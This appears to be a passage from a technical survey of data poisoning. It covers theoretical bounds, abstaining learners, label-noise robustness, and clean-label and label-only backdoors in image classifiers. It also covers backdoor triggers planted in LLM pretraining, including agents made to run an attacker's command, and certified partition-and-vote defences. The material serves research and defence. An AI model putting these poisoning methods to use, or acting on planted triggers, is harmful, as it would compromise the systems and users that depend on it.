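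*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) reports from earlier work that if the attacker may corrupt any fraction η of the data, the lowest error a learner can guarantee against targeted attacks is of order dη. An attacker with no particular test case in mind could cause an error of only about 2η. The extra factor of d arises because a targeted attacker can place all the corrupted examples near one test case. Suppose the inputs include d separate regions, each with probability about η. The attacker has enough examples to overwhelm the honest data in any one region, but not in all d. Every test case in those regions is therefore vulnerable, and the regions together have probability about dη.

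*Agnostic Learning Under Targeted Poisoning* proves that when the class does not contain the target, the attack can raise the error above that of the best rule in the class by about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, rather than dη. For d = 10 and η = 0.01, ignoring constants, the increase is about 0.32 rather than 0.1.

### Learners that may decline to answer

A learner that can say "I don't know" can also protect against the adversary by answering only when every rule that fits the data gives the same label, as the cautious learner does in the section on teaching. If the labels are correct, its answers are never wrong. Correctly labelled additions never make it decline more often, because they can only eliminate rules.

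The difficulty is how often the learner declines to predict in the first place. For thresholds, it declines only in the gap between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. For intervals, when the target labels everything negative, it declines on every input outside the training set, because a tiny positive interval around the new input would still be consistent with the training data.

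Balcan and colleagues (2022) extended such guarantees to data that may contain false labels. With each answer, their learner gives the amount of corruption up to which the answer is certain to be correct. Suppose a threshold learner has 30 negative examples to the right of an input. Any threshold that labels the input positive contradicts all 30, so "negative" is certain to be correct if the adversary has corrupted fewer than 30 examples.

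Declining to predict also helps when examples arrive one at a time. In the previous section's stream model, which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2023, the learner incurs no penalty for declining on an example the adversary inserted. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* proves the √T lower bound mentioned there for learners that are not given nature's distribution.

The proof for a million rounds uses a tree in which every branching point has 1,000 branches. The target is a single path down the tree, and an input is positive if it lies on that path. The stream consists of 1,000 blocks of 1,000 examples. In each block, the examples come at random from the 1,000 branches at one point on the path, and only one of those branches is positive. Each block is one step further down the path than the block before it. Nature supplies one block, chosen at random, and the adversary produces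 the others in the same way.

The learner cannot identify nature's block, so declining has a 1 in 1,000 chance of incurring a penalty. Until the positive branch appears, answering "negative" is wrong about as often. Over a million rounds, the total penalty is of order 1,000 whatever the learner does. A learner given the distribution would identify nature's block and decline in all the others.

For every class of VC dimension 1, and for axis-aligned rectangles, learners without this knowledge achieve a penalty of about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. They keep a score of how uncertain the labels of past examples would be if they had not seen those labels, and answer only when a mistake would lower the score by a set amount. The total amount the score can rise is bounded, which limits the number of mistakes. The randomly drawn examples are exchangeable, which limits how often the learners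 decline to answer on them.

A version of this method works for linear classifiers in the plane, with a penalty of about T^(2/3), or 10,000 over a million rounds. This is consistent with Blum and colleagues' result that no learner can protect individual test cases for the same class, because their attacker uses many additions to cause one failure. In the stream, the learner can decline to predict on those additions without penalty, and the failure counts as only one mistake. Nobody knows whether any learner can keep the penalty below a constant fraction of T for linear classifiers in three or more dimensions.

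The d² log T guarantee from the previous section assumes that the learner can obtain exact probabilities under nature's distribution. Estimating them directly would take a number of trusted random examples that grows as a power of T, with an exponent that increases with d. It is also not known whether far fewer would be enough.

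## Neural networks trained on random errors and on deliberate poison

Most of the guarantees so far concern learners simple enough to analyse mathematically. For neural networks, which may have billions of adjustable weights, the evidence comes mainly from experiments. Networks tolerate very many random errors, but an attacker who chooses which data to alter can control some of a network's outputs by changing a tiny share of its training data.

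### Random wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues mixed correctly labelled images with many more that they labelled at random. They used the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories).

| Dataset | Randomly labelled images per correct one | Accuracy on clean test images |
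|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | over 70%, allowing five guesses per image |

In the MNIST experiment, a random label was right one time in ten by chance, so of every 101 images of a digit, about 11 had the right label and about 10 had each of the nine wrong ones. That small lead was enough because random errors average out, as they do with two labels. Much of this averaging happens within each training batch, so larger batches made up for some of the noise.

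In another test, with 20 random labels per correct one, Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong digits more likely than others. Accuracy stayed about the same until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one.

Noise increases the amount of data a network needs. The network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST when there were 10 random labels for every correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

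*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this kind for networks that approach the best possible rule as clean data accumulates. If every wrong label is equally likely, such networks still approach that rule as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K−1)/K, where K is the number of categories. The limit is one half with two categories and 90% with ten, just above the roughly 89% of labels that were wrong in the MNIST experiment. The theorem applies to unlimited data, so it does not give the number of examples a network needs.

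Rolnick and colleagues stated their main assumption openly: a random process produces the errors, and no adversary does.

### Label errors chosen by an attacker

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tests a network that identifies vehicles by their sound. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, which changed 0.5% of the training labels, made the network classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks make up only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them can lower overall accuracy by at most about 3 points, a drop within the normal variation between training runs, according to the paper. If the 48 errors had been random, only one or two would have affected trucks.

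About five in six of the training trucks kept their correct label, so the averaging argument alone would not predict such a large effect. The result may depend on the small number of trucks in this network's training set.

Other attackers want a backdoor, which makes a network behave normally except when an input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern laid over an image. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant one by changing only labels, so that no training image contains the trigger. Researchers had generally believed that the images had to be altered. Changing 1,000 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 made the network give the attacker's chosen answer for 99.4% of images with the trigger, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.8 points. Simpler ways of choosing which labels to change were much less effective.

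*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) repeated the attack with 1,500 changed labels and the same type of network. The network classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer, compared with 0.1% when it was trained on correct labels. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.

Of the 1,500 changed labels, 1,297 were on trucks. If the errors had been random, about 150 would have been on trucks, spread over nine wrong categories, so fewer than 20 trucks would have been labelled "deer". Most trucks still had the right label after the attack, which helps explain why the network continued to recognise ordinary ones.

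The replication only partly succeeded. With a different trigger, a small patch of high-contrast pixels, Dey and Islam reached 32.4% in a single run, compared with the published 99.9%.

They also tested ways of finding the changed labels. One method compares each image's label with those of the most similar images. When they used the poisoned network to measure similarity, the method ranked a changed label as more suspicious than a correct one only 55% of the time (guessing would give 50%), because the network had learned to fit the false labels. When they used a separate image model trained without the labels, the figure was 97%.

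With the separate model, a related check removed the truck attack by deleting 6% of the data. On three harder pairs of categories, about a quarter of the attack's success remained. An attacker who knew about the check could choose changes that evaded it.

### A correctly labelled picture that changes one answer

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) attacked image classifiers without using false labels. They took a network already trained on a large collection of photographs and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. Developers often adapt existing networks this way when they have little data of their own.

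In each trial, the attacker wants the network to misclassify one particular test picture, such as one of a fish, and cannot alter that picture. Instead, the attacker adds a single picture of a dog to the training data, with its pixels changed slightly so that the network represents it internally much as it represents the fish. A person would still see an ordinary dog and label it correctly. Training the last layer to classify the altered picture as a dog makes it classify the fish as a dog too. The attacker must know the original network but not the rest of the training data.

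Shafahi and colleagues ran 1,099 trials, each with a different test picture, and the attack succeeded in all of them. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Overall test accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 points, and by at most 0.4, so a routine accuracy check would probably have missed the attack.

The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including the altered one. Many settings of the weights fit such a dataset, and one well-placed example can determine which one the network learns. The support vector machine in the previous section is vulnerable for a similar reason. Shafahi and colleagues caution that a 100% success rate is not generally possible when adapting a network to a new task.

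The attack was harder when training could change every layer. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, a single altered picture failed because training adjusted the earlier layers until they separated it from the test picture. With 50 altered pictures of dogs, the attack made the network misclassify a chosen picture of a bird about 60% of the time. In a similar test with frogs and airplanes, it succeeded for 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of unusual ones. Unusual pictures are easier targets because few unaltered training pictures resemble them.

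These networks had all been pretrained. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful clean-label attacks on deep networks that the victim trains from scratch. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cites evidence that the success rates of such attacks depend heavily on the experimental set-up, but notes that the attacks still work in many settings and that stronger ones may follow.

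### Changes that spoil a whole dataset

An attacker who can alter nearly every training image can ruin a network's overall accuracy while all the labels stay correct. *Better Safe Than Sorry* treats this as an attack, while *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) proposes it as protection. People would add slight noise to their photographs before posting them so that nobody could train a useful classifier on them. The noise makes each image very easy to fit, so the network relies on the noise and learns little about what the image shows. Test images do not contain the noise, so the network does badly on them.

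This protection only works if it covers almost all the data. In tests on CIFAR-10, a network performed well when 20% of its training images were clean. It learned almost nothing from the other 80%, but those images did not stop it from learning from the clean ones. The ERM guarantee in the previous section is similar, because correctly labelled additions cannot cancel the evidence in the random examples.

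Adversarial training can also defend a network when no clean images are available. The network learns to correctly classify every slightly changed version of a training image, including the most damaging one. The clean image is a slightly changed version of the altered one, so a network that succeeds also classifies the clean image correctly. *Better Safe Than Sorry* uses this reasoning to prove that the error on the original data is at most the worst-case error on the altered data. In its experiments, adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy.

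### Whether the number or the fraction matters

Theories of noise usually describe an adversary by the fraction of the training data it controls. For a large language model, a system trained to predict text, even a small fraction is a very large amount of text. If an attacker needed to control 0.1% of the data, larger training sets would make attacks harder.

Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, although some smaller models received half or double that. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned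 documents at random through the data.

The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase, and write normally otherwise. This worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. Larger models were not protected, even though the poisoned share of the data fell more than twentyfold.

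A likely reason is that ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so extra clean text gives the model no examples of normal writing after it. In the experiments with random labels, by contrast, every correctly labelled digit was evidence against the wrong labels on similar digits.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) so that a trigger would make them comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on whether this worked.

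The main study planted a trigger in text generators. It did not try to reduce a classifier's accuracy, so it does not show that 250 examples could do so. The poisoned fraction of the training data can still matter for overall quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how a language model's general performance declines as that fraction rises.

The study had other limits. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching trigger, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether triggers planted in the initial training survive the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones.

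In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They designed the poison to make an agent run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger.

The triggers still worked after the clean training. When 0.1% of the initial data was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. A trigger made of a rare string of symbols worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even with the largest model.

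This behaviour seems to need far more than 250 documents. The 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents. With the rare string and only 2,500 documents, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their comparison of model sizes does not separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of the poisoned fraction.

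An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a suitable web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a typical training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Allowing for a lower chance, the paper gives a range of 100,000 to one million pages, which it considers feasible with automated posting.

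Attackers may also target classifiers that keep learning from new data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a retraining scheme that AI companies use for safety classifiers. It found that poisoning 1% of an openly available classifier's training data could make the classifier flag up to 100% of the harmless queries in a chosen category.

### A guarantee from partition and vote

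A defender who can limit the number of altered examples can get a guarantee without knowing which ones they are or assuming that the rest were drawn at random. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into k separate groups, train one classifier on each, and have the classifiers vote on the label of each new input. Blum and colleagues' block learner in the previous section works in much the same way, but its guarantee concerns a random test case, while Levine and Feizi's method certifies each prediction individually.

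A fixed formula, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns each example to a group. The formula uses only the example itself, so adding or removing one example doesn't move any of the others. The change therefore affects only one group and can change only the vote of the classifier trained on that group. Training must also be deterministic, because otherwise a classifier's vote could change even if its data stayed the same.

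Suppose 250 classifiers vote 150 to 100 for "truck" over "deer". Each vote that switches to "deer" reduces the lead by two. After 24 switches, "truck" still wins by 126 to 124, but a 25th would produce a tie. The prediction therefore withstands 24 insertions or deletions, or 25 if the rule for ties favours "truck". Replacing an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the prediction withstands 12 replacements.

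The defender can calculate this from data that may already be poisoned. If an attacker made at most 24 changes, the original data differs from the defender's data by at most 24 changes, so training on it would have given the same prediction. The certificate does not show that the prediction is correct, because the classifiers might have been wrong on the original data too. It also offers no protection when the attacker can add any number of examples, as a worm's creator can.

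A larger number of groups allows a bigger lead, but each classifier then has less data and makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs:

| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half of test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
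| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The last column counts only images that the vote classifies correctly. On the easy MNIST digits, the defence lowers accuracy only slightly and withstands hundreds of changes. On CIFAR-10, it withstands nine changes among 50,000 training images and reaches only 70% accuracy. Dey and Islam's undefended network reached 92.6% on the same dataset, though with a different design. Using 250 groups instead of 50 reduces both accuracy and the number of changes withstood, because the individual classifiers become too weak to give one class a clear lead in the vote.

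The defence loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. Every classifier can then learn from all the images, and only the labels have to be divided into groups. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, this version reached 89.0% accuracy, and it would still classify at least half of the test images correctly if an attacker changed 392 labels. That is fewer than the 1,000 labels that Jha and colleagues changed to plant their backdoor.

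For the 250-document attack, the certificate would require at least 501 separately trained language models, even if they all gave the same answer. Dividing the largest model's 260 billion tokens among them would leave each with about 520 million, less than a tenth of the smallest training set in the study.

### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposed that no defence can do much better than partition and vote. Suppose the best learner needs n random, clean examples to classify a given input accurately. The paper conjectured that any learner with a training set of N examples can then tolerate at most N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If n is 1,000 and N is 50,000, the limit is on the order of 50. The conjecture assumes an adversary who can insert and delete examples and knows the distribution of the clean data.

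Partition and vote comes close to this limit. With the best learner, a defender can divide N examples into about N/n groups, each just large enough to train an accurate classifier. Most of these classifiers vote correctly, so an attacker has to flip a number of votes proportional to N/n to change the result.

The case for the upper limit is clearest when each input's label is unrelated to the others, so a learner can only memorise. With 1,000 equally likely inputs, the learner needs about 1,000 random examples to have a good chance of seeing a particular one. A training set of 50,000 contains about 50 copies of each input. An attacker who wants to change the answer for one input has to counter only those 50 copies, however much other data there is.

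A more general argument resembles Kearns and Li's two-target construction. Suppose two worlds require different answers for an input, but their data differ in only 1% of examples. A learner needs on the order of 100 clean examples to tell the worlds apart, because smaller samples will often contain none of the examples that differ. An adversary can make one world's data look like the other's by altering about 1% of the training set. The fraction the adversary must alter is therefore about one divided by the number of clean examples the learner needs.

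Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for this memorisation task, for matching a set of known groups to their labels, and for categories whose examples form equally wide bell curves around different centres. It remains unproved in general.

The previous section's error limit for targeted poisoning, of order dη, fits the same pattern for the hardest distributions. The limit becomes useless when the corrupted fraction η is about 1/d, or about N/d poisoned examples. Learning to a fixed accuracy from clean data takes a number of examples proportional to d, so N/d agrees with N/n. The conjecture is stronger because it applies to each particular task and input.

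*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* reports an earlier proof that, when even the best rule in the class makes mistakes, an adversary can drive any deterministic learner's error close to 100% on some distributions by corrupting only about 1/√N of the training data. This applies to partition and vote, which is deterministic. The weakness appears when an input's label is nearly random, which leaves the vote nearly tied. The paper shows that a learner can avoid such high error by making random choices, even if the adversary knows those choices in advance.

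The conjecture concerns attacks on one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates how much an attacker can reduce overall accuracy. The poison that changes one prediction may not affect another, and a single poisoned dataset may not change them all.

### Reducing the cost

If the conjecture is right, the way to withstand more poison is to find learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, a standard technique in which each classifier is trained on varied versions of its images. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers then needed half as much data for similar accuracy, so the researchers could use twice as many groups. The vote withstood roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

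Analyzing each classifier more closely can also strengthen the guarantee. Levine and Feizi's certificate assumes that one altered example is always enough to change a classifier's vote, but many classifiers would vote the same way anyway. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changed labels certain very wide networks can each withstand. If the networks are robust, dividing the data into a few large groups can give a stronger guarantee than dividing it into many small ones, and each classifier can keep more of the data.

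The method also extends to examples that depend on one another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to networks of linked items, where an attacker may add or remove links. The guarantee holds as long as changing one link or label cannot move any other link or label to a different group.

Certificates for text generators are still weak, but voting can protect against poisoning more than they guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tests an attack that alters 10% of the data used to teach a model which answers people prefer. In one test, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against a vote among 20 models trained on separate parts of the data. A worst-case certificate for 20 voters can cover at most ten changes, far fewer than this attack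 made. Voting may have helped because each model saw only a twentieth of the altered examples, though these still made up about 10% of its data. That would fit the finding that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than the fraction.
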